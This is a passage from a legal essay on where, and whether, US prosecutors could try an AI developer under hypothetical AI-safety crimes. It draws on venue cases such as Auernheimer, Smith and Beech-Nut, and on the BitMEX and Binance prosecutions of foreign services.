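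The effects on the 4,500 residents did not justify holding the trial where they lived. The court accepted that effects matter when Congress defines the forbidden conduct by them. For example, another part of the same computer law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage, and a trial for that crime could take place where the damage occurred. But the offence Auernheimer was charged with would have been complete even if he had destroyed the information at once and no owner had ever learned of it.

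Prosecutors also argued that the two men had failed to get permission from 4,500 people in New Jersey, and that a failure to act happens where the act should have been done. Courts apply that rule to people who fail to report to prison or to file a tax return. The Third Circuit said the rule holds only where the law already imposes a duty to do the act, and Auernheimer had no such duty. The example company might have one under an AI law. If a statute required developers to file safety results with an office in Washington before release, and punished failure to file, prosecutors could argue for a trial in Washington. The company would answer that filing is merely a condition for lawful deployment and that the crime is the deployment. Much would depend on the statute's wording, but the government would have a stronger case than it had in New Jersey.

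*Auernheimer* binds federal trial courts only within the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey but not New York, California or Virginia. But its treatment of effects is close to that of *Abouammo*, which applies nationwide. The Third Circuit also insisted that cybercrime does not happen in "some metaphysical location", and that people and computers are still in identifiable places. This reasoning helps the example company against a prosecutor in a state where it has only users, but much less in Virginia, where it rents a machine that runs the model.

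### The server's district

Timothy Smith, a software engineer and fisherman in Mobile, Alabama, took the coordinates of artificial fishing reefs from the website of StrikeLines. The company, based in Pensacola, Florida, sold the coordinates and stored them on servers in Orlando. The three cities are in different federal districts, and prosecutors charged Smith in Pensacola's.

In *United States v. Smith* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that the owner's location was not a proper venue for the charge of stealing trade secrets. The trial judge had reasoned that the owner feels the loss of a secret where the owner is. But the statute did not require the owner to lose anything, and although a theft implies a victim, the victim's location is not part of the thief's conduct. Mobile would have been a proper venue because Smith was there when he took the data. The court said it did not need to decide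 whether Orlando would also have been proper.

That leaves it unclear in that circuit whether the serving location can support venue. A more helpful precedent is the case of Stephen Buyer, a former member of Congress who bought shares on inside information and was tried in the Southern District of New York. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), the appeals court upheld venue in 2025 partly because a data centre in Purchase, New York, had handled part of the clearing of his trades. The trades were complete only once they were written to storage that included a server in Manhattan. Purchase and Manhattan are both in the Southern District.

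A prosecutor in an AI case could argue that the data centre in Virginia plays much the same role for a model. It carries out what the defendant set in motion, and nobody has to be in the building. The comparison is limited because securities law has its own venue provision, which allows trial wherever "any act or transaction constituting the violation occurred", and a trade is plainly a transaction. The proposed AI offences contain no such provision in the versions described above. The New York appeals court has also considered whether traders could foresee that their orders would go through Manhattan. The example company rents particular machines and knows where they are, but a customer may not know that the gateway sent their request to Virginia instead of Ohio.

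### What happens if prosecutors choose wrongly

Smith argued before the Supreme Court that the government should not get to try him again after trying him in the wrong place. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in June 2023. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2023) explains, a new trial is the usual remedy when an error spoils a conviction, and the Court found nothing in the text or history of the two clauses to justify an exception. The ban on double jeopardy, which prevents the government from trying someone again after an acquittal, did not help him either, because a ruling on venue, unlike an acquittal, does not decide whether the prosecution established guilt.

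If prosecutors in Manhattan convicted the example company and an appeals court later decided that the case belonged in California, the government could start again in San Francisco. The company would have gained time and perhaps a more sympathetic jury, but only if it had objected to the venue promptly, because a defendant who waits too long loses the right to object. A prosecutor who chooses a questionable venue therefore mainly risks wasting years.

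### "Approve for release"

Suppose Congress made it a crime to approve the release of a model that had failed a required safety test, without a special venue rule. The example company's executives approve their model in San Francisco on Monday. The approval is the only conduct, and the failed test is a circumstance. The crime is complete on Monday, even if the engineers never open the gateway and the approval stays in a drawer like the hypothetical false document.

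This is close to the kind of statute that Barnes & Thornburg describes. The trial would have to be in the Northern District of California. The model starts to run in Virginia on Tuesday and someone first uses it in New York on Wednesday, but both events would come too late to establish venue in those states. Requiring that the executives intend the public to use the model throughout the United States would not change this, since that would be another mental element.

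If the company can be guilty without releasing anything, the words "for release" do not make the release part of the crime. A prosecutor in New York might cite *Rodriguez-Moreno*, where the phrase about a crime of violence made the kidnapping part of the crime, but prosecutors in that case had to prove that the kidnapping took place. "For release" would work more like the purpose of sending dentures to another state, which did not make Delaware a place where the crime occurred. Congress could make the release part of the crime by punishing anyone who "approves and releases" an unsafe model, because the prosecution would then have to prove both acts.

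Approval could still happen in more than one place. If the company's rules required a vote of its directors and one of them voted by video from Manhattan, the prosecutor could argue that part of the approval occurred there. The argument would depend on whose vote or signature counted as the approval. If an executive only listened to the call from Manhattan, no part of the approval would occur there. Under the draft, a company could at least predict, nearly always, which court would try the case. It could also influence which court that was by choosing where its executives met.

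### "Provide access"

Suppose Congress made it a crime to provide users with access to a model that had failed its test. San Francisco would remain a proper place for trial, because staff there decide who may use the model and order it opened to them. Virginia is also a strong candidate, because the machines there produce the answers, and it is hard to describe providing access to a model without including running it. A request sent to Virginia from Paris would count as much as one from New York. There is still no basis for a trial in Texas. The Irish data centre raises a separate difficulty about crimes committed abroad, which the cases on foreign services that took American customers address.

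Whether the offence occurred in New York is contested. Suppose a woman in Manhattan opens an account on Wednesday and asks the model questions every day for a month. The prosecutor would again argue that nobody can provide access without someone to receive it. The company also sends her an answer each time, which makes its conduct more like that of a man in Maryland who telephones a witness in Missouri to threaten her. Coleman gives that call as an example of conduct that may reach a district where the defendant is not physically present. On this view, each answer is another act of providing access, and under section 3237(a) the offence "continued" in New York.

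The defence would reply that typing the question and reading the answer are the customer's acts, and that the company's part ends when its machine in Virginia sends the reply, much as the denture seller's part ended at the mailbox. It would add that if the company committed a crime, it did so when it opened the gateway on Tuesday, before the customer had an account. Under *Abouammo*, later events cannot change where a completed crime occurred.

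The prosecutor has a good reply to the last of these points, which is that a crime can continue after it is legally complete. The kidnapping in Rodriguez-Moreno was complete in Texas as soon as the group had seized the man, but it continued through several more states. Abouammo, by contrast, had finished falsifying the invoice before it left his house. Providing access is more like holding someone captive, because it continues until the provider stops.

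But an offence can continue over time without spreading to new places. If the kidnappers had kept their hostage in one Texas cellar for a month, the crime would have continued every day, but only in Texas. A court could accept that each answer prolongs the example company's offence and still find that the offence continues only in San Francisco and Virginia. To bring the case in New York, the prosecutor has to show that delivering the answer to the user is part of what the company does. The telephone comparison supports this, as does any wording that requires a recipient. The Third Circuit's statement that courts should construe venue narrowly counts against it.

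*Smith* gives the prosecutor a little support. Although Pensacola's district was the wrong venue for the charge of taking StrikeLines' data, the Eleventh Circuit upheld Smith's conviction there for sending a threat to extort something from the company. He was in Mobile and had sent text messages to its owners. This is weak authority, however, because Smith argued that the venue error on the theft charge should also overturn the extortion conviction, and did not separately argue that the threat occurred only in Alabama.

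New York has a plausible claim under this draft, much stronger than the one New Jersey had against Auernheimer. He took data from machines in Texas and Georgia, and although he emailed some of the people affected, the government had no evidence that any of them were in New Jersey. The example company opens accounts for New Yorkers and sends them what they ask for. No court has decided the point for an AI service, and a small change to the statute might decide it. A ban on "supplying answers to any person" would favour the prosecutor, while a ban on "making the model available" would favour the defence, because a model can be available before anyone uses it.

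Venue also depends on how prosecutors count the offences. If a month of access is one continuing crime, one proper district is enough for all of it. If each answer is a separate crime, the court must check venue for each count, as the Third Circuit did with the charges against Auernheimer. An answer sent from Virginia to a user in Boston would then not support venue in Manhattan. The government would have to prove venue only on the balance of probabilities, and the obvious evidence would be the provider's records of where requests began and where inference ran.

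### The conspiracy route

A prosecutor who wanted a trial in New York could charge conspiracy instead. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and it can be tried wherever any member did an act to further the plan. Kagan mentioned in *Abouammo* that this is so even where the government does not have to prove such an act to convict. She left that rule unchanged but refused to extend it to the false invoice case, as the government had hoped, because the offence was not a step towards some other crime.

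This rule would allow trials in more places even under the narrow draft. Suppose two executives agreed in San Francisco to approve the model despite the test, and sent a colleague to Manhattan to persuade a reluctant director to vote for it. Her trip furthered the plan, so a conspiracy trial could take place in New York even though the approval happened in California. Under the "provide access" draft, a trial could also take place there if a salesman signed up a bank on Wall Street. Texas might become a possible venue again if an engineer there copied the weights to Virginia after the executives made their agreement. The earlier training run would not count, because it happened before there was a plan.

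Critics have long complained that this lets the government choose its court. Justice Robert Jackson objected in *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949) that the government could try a defendant far from anywhere he had acted, because a confederate had done something trivial and innocent in the district it preferred. In *Cabrales*, for example, the Court would not allow a trial in Missouri for the laundering, but it noted that the government could try the defendant there for conspiracy if it proved the agreement it had alleged. A firm with offices and customers in most states is especially exposed, since some employee will have sent an email or attended a meeting in almost any district.

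The defence of the rule is that people who plan a crime together are responsible for what the others do to carry it out, and that they may be in different districts from the start. But the rule has limits. The government also charged Auernheimer with conspiracy, and it still lost because it could not show that either man had acted in New Jersey. Prosecutors must also prove an agreement to commit the offence. If the executives honestly believed that the model had passed its test, there would be no conspiracy to release an unsafe one, even if salesmen visited New York.

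### The case for trial where victims are

The government's ability to choose the court was a prominent concern in the reaction to *Abouammo*. The Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* quotes Michael Fox of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that filed a brief in the case, as saying that the Ninth Circuit's approach had let prosecutors "forum-shop by strategically deploying agents from specific districts". If the location of an investigation could decide the place of trial, the FBI could choose the court by assigning the case to an office in that district. An effects rule would give the government an even wider choice in a case about a popular AI model, because such a model has users in every federal district.

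There are still reasons to hold the trial near the victims. They are often the main witnesses, and the people of a town where a model caused an accident have a stake in the case that a jury in San Francisco may not share. Some of the San Francisco jurors might work for the developer or its competitors. Hardship is also a weaker objection for a large company that sells to New Yorkers than it was for Auernheimer, whom the government brought more than a thousand miles from Arkansas. The Constitution guarantees a trial where the crime happened rather than where the accused lives, and the Justice Department points out in its brief on Buyer that this holds wherever the accused was at the time.

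The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applies a "substantial contacts" test that considers where the defendant acted, the nature of the crime, where its effects fell and which district is best suited to establishing the facts. Prosecutors in *Auernheimer* tried to use the test to justify a trial in New Jersey. The Third Circuit replied that even the Second Circuit uses it only to rule out an otherwise lawful venue that would be unfair, and that no case had relied on the place of the effects alone. A judge applying the test to the example company in Manhattan would therefore first have to find that some of the company's conduct occurred there. If it did, the company's business in the city would probably satisfy the test easily.

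Judges can also move a trial for the convenience of a victim or witness, but the Congressional Research Service's *Venue* (2018) says they rarely do. All the arguments about victims are weaker when the offence is endangerment. The example company has no victim yet, only users who may have been in danger, and they are spread across the country, so their locations do not favour one district over another.

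If Congress wanted trials where people are hurt, its safest course would be to make the injury part of the forbidden conduct. The Eleventh Circuit gave the Hobbs Act, a federal robbery and extortion law, as an example of a similar approach. The Act forbids affecting commerce, so courts have allowed trials where commerce was affected. A general reference to commerce is not enough, though. The trade secrets law under which prosecutors charged Smith also required a link with interstate commerce, but the Eleventh Circuit held that the link was not part of the defendant's conduct. The words "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill look more like Smith's statute than the Hobbs Act, since a company can meet them without affecting commerce. Coleman thinks courts will have to reconsider Hobbs Act venue after *Abouammo*. Courts already disagree about where prosecutors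 can try false statements to the government. Some circuits allow trial where the statement could have affected an official decision, but the Ninth Circuit does not.

### Could Congress simply name the place?

Congress could instead write a venue clause that lets prosecutors try the crime of approving an unsafe model in any district where a user later obtained access to it. Footnote 3 of *Abouammo* leaves open whether this would work. Kagan noted that the Court has used its conduct test only where Congress had not specified a venue. She added that Congress cannot have the final word on what a constitutional rule means, but that the Court has sometimes suggested that Congress's view "may make a difference to the analysis".

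Coleman accepts that Congress, which has the power to define a crime, arguably has some power to define where it happens, but objects that a law sending every bank fraud trial in the country to Arkansas would make the constitutional protection worthless. Coleman suggests that the place should have a rational connection with the alleged crime. New York would pass that test for the example company, which has customers there. But the clauses require trial where the crime was committed, which is a stricter test, and Missouri's obvious connection with Cabrales's drug money was not enough.

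The clause would thus be safest, though least needed, in a statute that bans providing users with access. Part of the company's conduct may already occur in New York under such a ban, and the clause would settle any doubt. If the statute prohibited only the approval in San Francisco, the company would have committed no part of the crime in New York, and the government would be relying on the clause alone.

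## Beech-Nut: where a company introduces an unsafe product into commerce

American food and drug law makes it a crime to release an unsafe product even if no one has been hurt, so it is an obvious model for an AI offence. Section 331(a) of title 21 of the US Code prohibits the "introduction or delivery for introduction into interstate commerce" of adulterated or misbranded food. It also prohibits causing either act, as the Justice Department (2018) stated in a complaint against a creamery, so an executive can be guilty without personally shipping the food.

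The basic offence is a misdemeanour that requires neither intent nor knowledge. The Supreme Court has upheld the convictions of executives who had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to. In a case that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported, a judge told the jury that this is because the law deals with parts of people's lives and health that are "largely beyond self-protection".

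People who use an AI model are in much the same position as shoppers who cannot test what is in a jar. Omitting intent from the offense would not make venue harder for prosecutors to establish, because a mental element cannot determine the place of trial. They would still have to show where the model was introduced into commerce.

### The apple juice

Beech-Nut made apple juice for babies from concentrate and labelled it as pure juice. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *U.S. v. Beech-Nut Nutrition Corp* (1989), from 1977 the company bought all its apple concentrate from one supplier, Universal, for 50 cents to a dollar a gallon less than it had paid before. Beech-Nut's head of research began to warn in 1978 that the concentrate might be fake, and an outside laboratory found the next year that it was mostly sugar syrup. John Lavery, the vice president in charge of operations, kept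 buying it. When a plant manager in San Jose, California, reported that about 95,000 pounds of it was "almost pure corn syrup", Lavery told him to use it in the mixed juices.

Niels Hoyvald, who became president in 1981, was also warned, and told Lavery that he would not approve a new supplier until 1983. The company dropped Universal in June 1982, after a detective hired by a trade association told Lavery that a lawsuit was coming. It still had millions of dollars' worth of finished products made from the fake concentrate. That August, Hoyvald had the New York stock moved out of state so that state officials could not seize it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *P. M. Briefing: Phony Juice Conviction Stands*, the indictment alleged shipments to 20 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and five foreign countries. Beech-Nut pleaded guilty to 215 counts and agreed to pay a $2 million fine,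 a record at the time.

Beech-Nut's plants were in San Jose and in Canajoharie, which is in the Northern District of New York. But the government brought the case in the Eastern District, which covers Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island. The Justice Department's *John F. Lavery, Petitioner v. United States of America* (1989) notes that the indictment named the company, both executives and the concentrate suppliers together. A jury convicted Hoyvald on 359 counts of introducing adulterated and misbranded juice into interstate commerce, and Lavery on 429 such counts as well as conspiracy and mail fraud. The judge sentenced each man to a year and a day in prison and fined him $100,000.

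In March 1989 the Second Circuit reversed all the food and drug convictions because the venue was wrong. Its opinion said that a district is not a proper venue if "the only acts performed by the defendant were preparatory to the offense", a rule the court later quoted in *United States v. Abdallah*. Buying concentrate and planning sales are preparatory because they come before the juice enters commerce. If Beech-Nut had bought the syrup, bottled it and then discarded it, it would not have introduced anything into commerce.

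Prosecutors had placed the crime at the point of shipment before. In a 1958 case, Judge Chesnut described a charge that the defendants introduced jars of decomposed apple sauce into commerce "at Baltimore, Maryland", although the jars were bound for Washington.

The reversal did not affect Lavery's convictions for conspiracy and mail fraud, which concerned the scheme rather than the product. It left Hoyvald with no convictions. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Head of Beech-Nut Admits Guilt* (1989) reports that he pleaded guilty that November to 10 felony food and drug counts before the same judge in Brooklyn and received probation, community service and a fine. By pleading guilty, he gave up any objection to venue.

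### Dentures in the mail

The Supreme Court had dealt with a similar verb in *United States v. Johnson* (1944), the denture case that Justice Kagan relied on in *Abouammo*. The Federal Denture Act of 1942 made it unlawful to use the mails "for the purpose of sending or bringing into" a state any dentures made from a cast taken by someone not licensed to practise dentistry there. Justice Frankfurter held for a majority of five that the government had to try the Chicago sender in Illinois, not in Delaware, where the dentures arrived.

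Frankfurter contrasted the Denture Act with the Elkins Act, a law against transporting goods at illegal freight rates. He called transportation "inescapably a process, a continuing phenomenon". The Congressional Research Service notes that in 1908 the Court upheld a trial under the Elkins Act in western Missouri over goods that Armour sent by rail from Kansas to New York. The Elkins Act expressly allowed trial in any district along the route, but the Denture Act had no such clause, even though the Postmaster General had suggested that Congress consider allowing trial at the place of delivery.

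Four justices dissented. Justice Stanley Reed argued that a sender uses the mails wherever the postal service handles the package, including Delaware. He reasoned that the Act was meant to protect patients from ill-fitting dentures, so the injury would normally occur where the dentures arrived, and prosecutors there would have the most interest in the case. Frankfurter was more concerned about the hardship of a distant trial and about prosecutors choosing a court that favoured them. He added that enforcement did not depend on a local prosecutor, because the Attorney General supervises all federal prosecutors.

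Frankfurter based this on the statute, though, and accepted that Congress could constitutionally allow trial in any district through which the dentures passed. In 1948 Congress enacted a much broader rule, the second paragraph of section 3237(a), which covers any offence involving the mails or "transportation in interstate or foreign commerce". It treats such an offence as continuing, and allows trial in any district "from, through, or into which" the commerce or mail moves. The revisers explain in their note, included in the U.S. Code (2010), that they added the paragraph in response to *Johnson*.

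The paragraph had been law for four decades when the government lost the food and drug counts in *Beech-Nut*. Its wording suggests that it would not help in such a case, because it applies to places that the goods pass through, and preparing a crime in Brooklyn does not send goods through Brooklyn. A charge about juice that went from San Jose to a supermarket in Queens would have fit the paragraph much better.

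The crime in *Johnson* was complete before the journey, and Congress wrote the paragraph to change the result of that case. This weakens the argument that the paragraph never applies to introduction because that crime is complete when the goods enter commerce. A defendant has a better argument when the charge is only "delivery for introduction", because a company could commit that offence without any transportation taking place, for example by handing juice to a haulier whose truck then broke down in the yard.

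### From the juice to the API

Except for the product, each part of Beech-Nut's business seems to have a counterpart in the example company. The training cluster in Texas corresponds to the factory, the data centre in Virginia to the warehouse, the network to the carrier and the user's screen in New York to the place of delivery. The comparison fails for the product, as it did with the verb "supply", because the model that failed the safety test stays in Virginia.

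The unsafe model does travel once, when engineers copy its weights to the serving machines. If that is the introduction, and the copy starts in Texas, then Texas becomes a proper venue for the first time under a law about release. The second paragraph might add Virginia, where the copy arrives. New York would not be a proper venue. Venue would also depend on where the file happened to be stored, because the crime would begin in Oregon if the engineers used a backup there. The company would object that it had only moved its own file between machines it controlled, and that nothing entered commerce until a customer could use the model. That objection is weaker for a developer that gives Amazon a copy to host on Bedrock, because doing so is much more like handing crates to a carrier and fits the phrase "delivery for introduction" well.

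The more natural reading is that the company introduces its model when it opens the gateway on Tuesday, since customers can use the model from then on. That makes a trial in San Francisco harder to justify, because under the *Beech-Nut* rule the defence could call the executives' approval on Monday mere preparation, like the purchase of the concentrate. The Justice Department's *False Statements and Venue*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, argues that preparation should count when it is an integral part of the crime, so that the defendant can fairly be said to have begun committing it. An order that engineers carry out the next day probably qualifies. If the AI law copied the food law's words about causing an introduction, prosecutors could also argue that the executives caused it from their office. A trial in San Francisco would be easiest to justify if the engineer who opened the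 gateway was there too.

A prosecutor in New York would prefer to treat each answer as a shipment that the company introduces into commerce in Virginia. The second paragraph would then allow a trial in New York, where the answer arrives, if streaming text counts as transportation. The paragraph requires the mails, an import or "transportation" in commerce, so interstate commerce alone is not enough.

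The best authority for the prosecutor is *United States v. Cameron* (2012), in which the First Circuit applied the paragraph to transporting and receiving child sexual abuse images through internet services, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Transportation can therefore be electronic. But the images in that case were the forbidden material, and they reached the recipient. A user in New York who asks an AI model for a recipe receives only a harmless answer, even if the model failed a test. *Cameron* would help the prosecutor much more if the AI law treated a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, as the unsafe product.

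The defence might add that the company ships nothing, because the user sends a request to Virginia and fetches the answer. But in *United States v. Elliott* (2017), the Sixth Circuit allowed people who ran a Florida "pill mill", a business supplying illicit prescriptions, to be tried in eastern Kentucky because 20% of its customers drove down from Kentucky. On that reasoning, New York might be a proper venue even if its residents collect their answers from Virginia. However, the Sixth Circuit relied on decisions older than *Rodriguez-Moreno*, and a rule based on where customers live is hard to reconcile with *Abouammo*.

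If an answer counts as transportation, the word "through" in the paragraph, read literally, would allow a trial in any state the data crosses. Data going from Virginia to New York may cross Maryland, Delaware and New Jersey, and its path can change from one minute to the next. The Second Circuit rejected a comparable claim in *United States v. Brennan* (1999), a mail fraud case in which the letters had only passed through the district. A court would have even more reason to reject the claim here, since the company has no dealings with Delaware in that transaction and may not know the data went there.

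| What counts as introducing the model | Where the introduction happens | Where else the second paragraph might allow trial |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights to the serving machines | Texas, if the copy starts there | Virginia |
| Opening the gateway | San Francisco, and arguably Virginia | Probably nowhere, because no answer has moved yet |
| Sending each answer | Virginia | New York, if a streamed answer is "transportation" |

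An answer sent from Ireland to Seoul may never pass through an American district, so prosecutors would have to rely on one of the first two readings in that case.

### Copying the verb into an AI law

If a legislature used the food law's wording, the crime could be complete before anyone used the model. "Delivery for introduction" would also cover a developer that gives its model to a cloud company but never runs it for the public, while a ban on operating an unsafe model might not cover that developer.

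The verb "introduce" is less useful after the launch. Each new shipment of juice can be a new introduction, but a company might introduce a model only once. If the example company's model had passed its test before release and failed a second test a month later, the defence could argue that the introduction was lawful and that keeping the model online was not another one. Food law has a separate offence, section 331(k), for acts that cause food to become adulterated while a company holds it for sale after its ingredients have crossed state lines. A similar offence for AI could cover an update that removes a safeguard from the copy in Virginia, but it wouldn't cover a company that kept serving an unchanged model after learning it was unsafe.

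The drafter could remove much of the doubt by defining "introduce" to include giving a person in another state access to the model over a network, for as long as the access lasts. A venue clause could then name the district where the user receives the answers. *Johnson* gives this some constitutional support, since Frankfurter wrote that Congress may extend a continuing offence "over the whole area through which force propelled by an offender operates". An answer that the company sends to New York fits those words better than an approval that stays in San Francisco. But the clause would also give prosecutors the wide choice of court that worried Frankfurter.

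The Denture Act, as he read it, suggests a narrower arrangement. The sender was tried where the dentures were sent from, and the unlicensed dentist who ordered them was tried where they arrived. An AI law could similarly have the developer tried where it released the model, and a New York firm that knowingly resold access tried in New York.

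## BitMEX and Binance: foreign services that took American customers

Suppose the example company has its headquarters in Seoul, trains its model nearby and runs it only in Ireland. It has no offices or machines in the United States, but software firms in New York pay to use the model through the API. An American prosecutor would have to show that American law applied before arguing about which district could try the case. The closest precedents are the prosecutions of BitMEX and Binance, two foreign cryptocurrency exchanges that had many American customers.

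### A rule for businesses "wherever located"

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, covers "money services businesses", such as firms that transfer money for customers. A federal regulation, 31 CFR 1010.100(ff), defines one as a person "wherever located" who does business "wholly or in substantial part within the United States", even if only occasionally. When the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adopted this wording in 2011, it said the rule included businesses abroad. Whether the rule covers a company therefore doesn't depend on where it is incorporated or where its servers are. Some American states use similar "doing business" wording in their AI laws, and the EU's test is whether a model has reached its market.

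A business that meets the definition must set up an anti-money-laundering programme within 90 days of opening, register with FinCEN within 180 days, and report suspicious transactions. Under *18 USC 1960*, anyone who knowingly runs or owns any part of an unlicensed money transmitting business faces up to five years in prison. A business is unlicensed if it has not registered with FinCEN, or if it lacks a state licence and the state makes operating without one a crime. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew about the state licence requirement. The Bank Secrecy Act also makes it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain the anti-money-laundering programme.

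Section 1960 punishes running the business, so dealing with customers in New York is arguably part of the crime. The Bank Secrecy Act instead punishes a failure to act, and the American business creates the duty to act. A prosecutor could place that failure in the United States even if every machine was in Ireland, as with a developer that fails to file safety results in Washington.

### BitMEX

On 1 October 2020, prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against BitMEX's three founders, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed, and its first employee, Gregory Dwyer. Each faced one count of violating the Bank Secrecy Act and one of conspiring to do so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2020) describes BitMEX as a futures commission merchant, a firm that takes orders for futures contracts and accepts customers' property as security, so the case did not depend on the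 definition of a money services business. Prosecutors argued that American rules applied because BitMEX provided these services to customers in the United States.

BitMEX said in 2015 that it was leaving the American market. But in May 2018 it parked three rented Lamborghinis outside a cryptocurrency conference in Manhattan, and that September its records still showed thousands of active accounts with American locations. To block Americans, it checked each customer's IP address, which shows roughly where a computer is connected, but it did this only once. Someone who passed the check on holiday in Mexico could go home to Chicago and keep trading. BitMEX also offered access through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and did nothing about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user seem to be in another country.

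BitMEX had closer ties to the United States than its registration suggested. Its parent companies had registered in the Seychelles, where they never had an office, but its staff handled customer support and marketing from Manhattan from 2017 to early 2019. Reed lived in Massachusetts, where agents arrested him on the day of the announcement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged With Violation* describes the other three as still at large. The Seoul company has no American office, and none of its executives live in the United States, so a case against it would have to rest on weaker ties to the United States than this one did.

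### Binance

The Binance case did use the "substantial part" test. The company pleaded guilty in Seattle in November 2023 to conspiracy, failing to register as a money transmitting business and violating sanctions law. Its Canadian founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering.

According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), a civil settlement, Binance had more than a million American customers on its main site and over 100 staff based in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) cites an internal report of 2.5 million American customers in September 2020, a year after Binance had supposedly blocked them. In October 2020, staff changed the label on those customers from "United States" to "UNKWN".

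For two years Binance had no location controls. From mid-2019, a user with an American IP address only had to certify that they were not American. Staff advised valuable customers to use VPNs or to submit new documents from an offshore company. FinCEN also describes hundreds of brokers, some of whom could open unlimited accounts for their clients without Binance checking who the clients were.

In October 2020 an employee told Zhao that an American trading firm was reaching Binance's API through a technology vendor's service in Tokyo. Zhao replied that the firm should make sure it did not connect from an American address, and added, "Don't leave anything in writing." An IP address shows where a customer's software connects from, which may be far from the customer. The same problem applies directly to AI services, because the Seoul company's gateway would treat a New York firm as Japanese if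 the firm ran its software on a rented machine in Tokyo.

### The sentences, the pardons and the value of a plea

All the defendants pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* lists the sentences and pardons of every defendant except Binance. The IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023) reports Binance's penalty.

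| Defendant | Court | Penalty | Pardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Hayes | Manhattan | Two years' probation, including six months' home confinement (May 2022) | 27 March 2025 |
| Benjamin Delo | Manhattan | 30 months' probation (June 2022) | 27 March 2025 |
| Samuel Reed | Manhattan | 18 months' probation (July 2022) | 27 March 2025 |
| Gregory Dwyer | Manhattan | One year's probation and a $150,000 fine (November 2022) | 27 March 2025 |
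| HDR Global Trading (BitMEX) | Manhattan | $100 million fine and two years' probation (January 2025) | 27 March 2025 |
| Changpeng Zhao | Seattle | Four months in prison and a $50 million fine (April 2024) | 21 October 2025 |
| Binance | Seattle | About $4.3 billion in fines and forfeiture (agreed November 2023) | None listed |

Hayes and Delo also agreed to pay $10 million each, according to Blockworks. Prosecutors had asked for 36 months in prison for Zhao.

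Weiss (2025) reports that the White House confirmed Zhao's pardon on 23 October and called the case part of the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency". That description does not fit BitMEX, whose founders were indicted in 2020, during Trump's first term. A pardon relieves a person of the consequences of a conviction, but it is not a ruling that American law does not apply to foreign services. The Justice Department's money laundering lawyers kept bringing cases against cryptocurrency companies, and that December they filed a plea agreement with one of them, Paxful Holdings (U.S. Department of Justice, *Plea Agreement*, 2025).

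The pleas establish less than the size of the penalties suggests. A defendant who pleads guilty accepts the charge, usually in return for a more predictable punishment, and the judge checks that the admitted facts support it without hearing anyone argue the other side. The Seattle court did not have to decide how much American business is "substantial". Nor did it have to settle a dispute about the district, because the defendants, like Hoyvald in the apple juice case, gave up any objection to venue. In the FinCEN settlement, Binance admitted only the facts in its plea agreement and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

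The pleas are still good evidence of how prosecutors read the law. They also suggest that a rich company with experienced lawyers did not want to risk billions of dollars on a jurisdictional defence. But the Seoul company could raise that defence, and a judge would be free to accept it.

### The presumption against extraterritoriality

The company would begin with the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States. The Supreme Court has made this presumption a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably instructed" that a provision should apply to foreign conduct (the Court's words, quoted in McDermott Will & Emery's *Supreme Court Limits the Lanham Act's Extraterritorial Reach*). If Congress has not, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what it regulates or protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to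 that focus took place in the United States.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York, arguing that some of the deception took place in Florida. The Court held that this was not enough, because the focus of the securities law was the purchase or sale. It also held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption against applying US law abroad. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court found that the federal racketeering law applies to some foreign conduct, because several of the crimes that can support a racketeering charge plainly apply abroad. Congress therefore does not have to use a set phrase, but the evidence of its intention must be clear.

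In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks. Those companies sold mostly to customers abroad. The American Law Institute recounts that the appeals court had approved liability for all the foreign conduct because of its impact within the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and limited the law to trademark use in American commerce. The justices agreed that the appeals court had gone too far, but the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* describes a sharp division over the test. Five justices required the relevant conduct to occur in the United States, while the other four would have asked whether it was likely to confuse consumers there,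 wherever the defendant acted.

These were civil cases, and in criminal cases lower courts have often relied on older decisions to apply statutes abroad. The best known is *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which let courts infer that Congress meant to punish frauds against the government wherever they happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) suggests that *Morrison* and *RJR Nabisco* call for a narrower approach, and *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes* (2018) questions *Bowman*'s continuing relevance. *Bowman* would only weakly support an AI prosecution anyway, since the victims of an unsafe model would mostly be private people.

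If Congress banned approving an unsafe model for release and said nothing about foreign conduct, the Seoul company would probably have committed no American crime. Its executives approved the model in Seoul, and the effects on New York customers would not bring that approval under the statute. The words "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which appear in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would not help prosecutors much after *Morrison*.

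The prosecutor has a better chance under a ban on providing users with access, because part of that conduct arguably takes place in New York. *Abitron* gives this argument some support, because under it foreign companies can still be liable for using a trademark in American commerce. The company would reply as the San Francisco company does on venue, but the stakes are higher here than on venue, where a prosecutor who loses can try again in another district.

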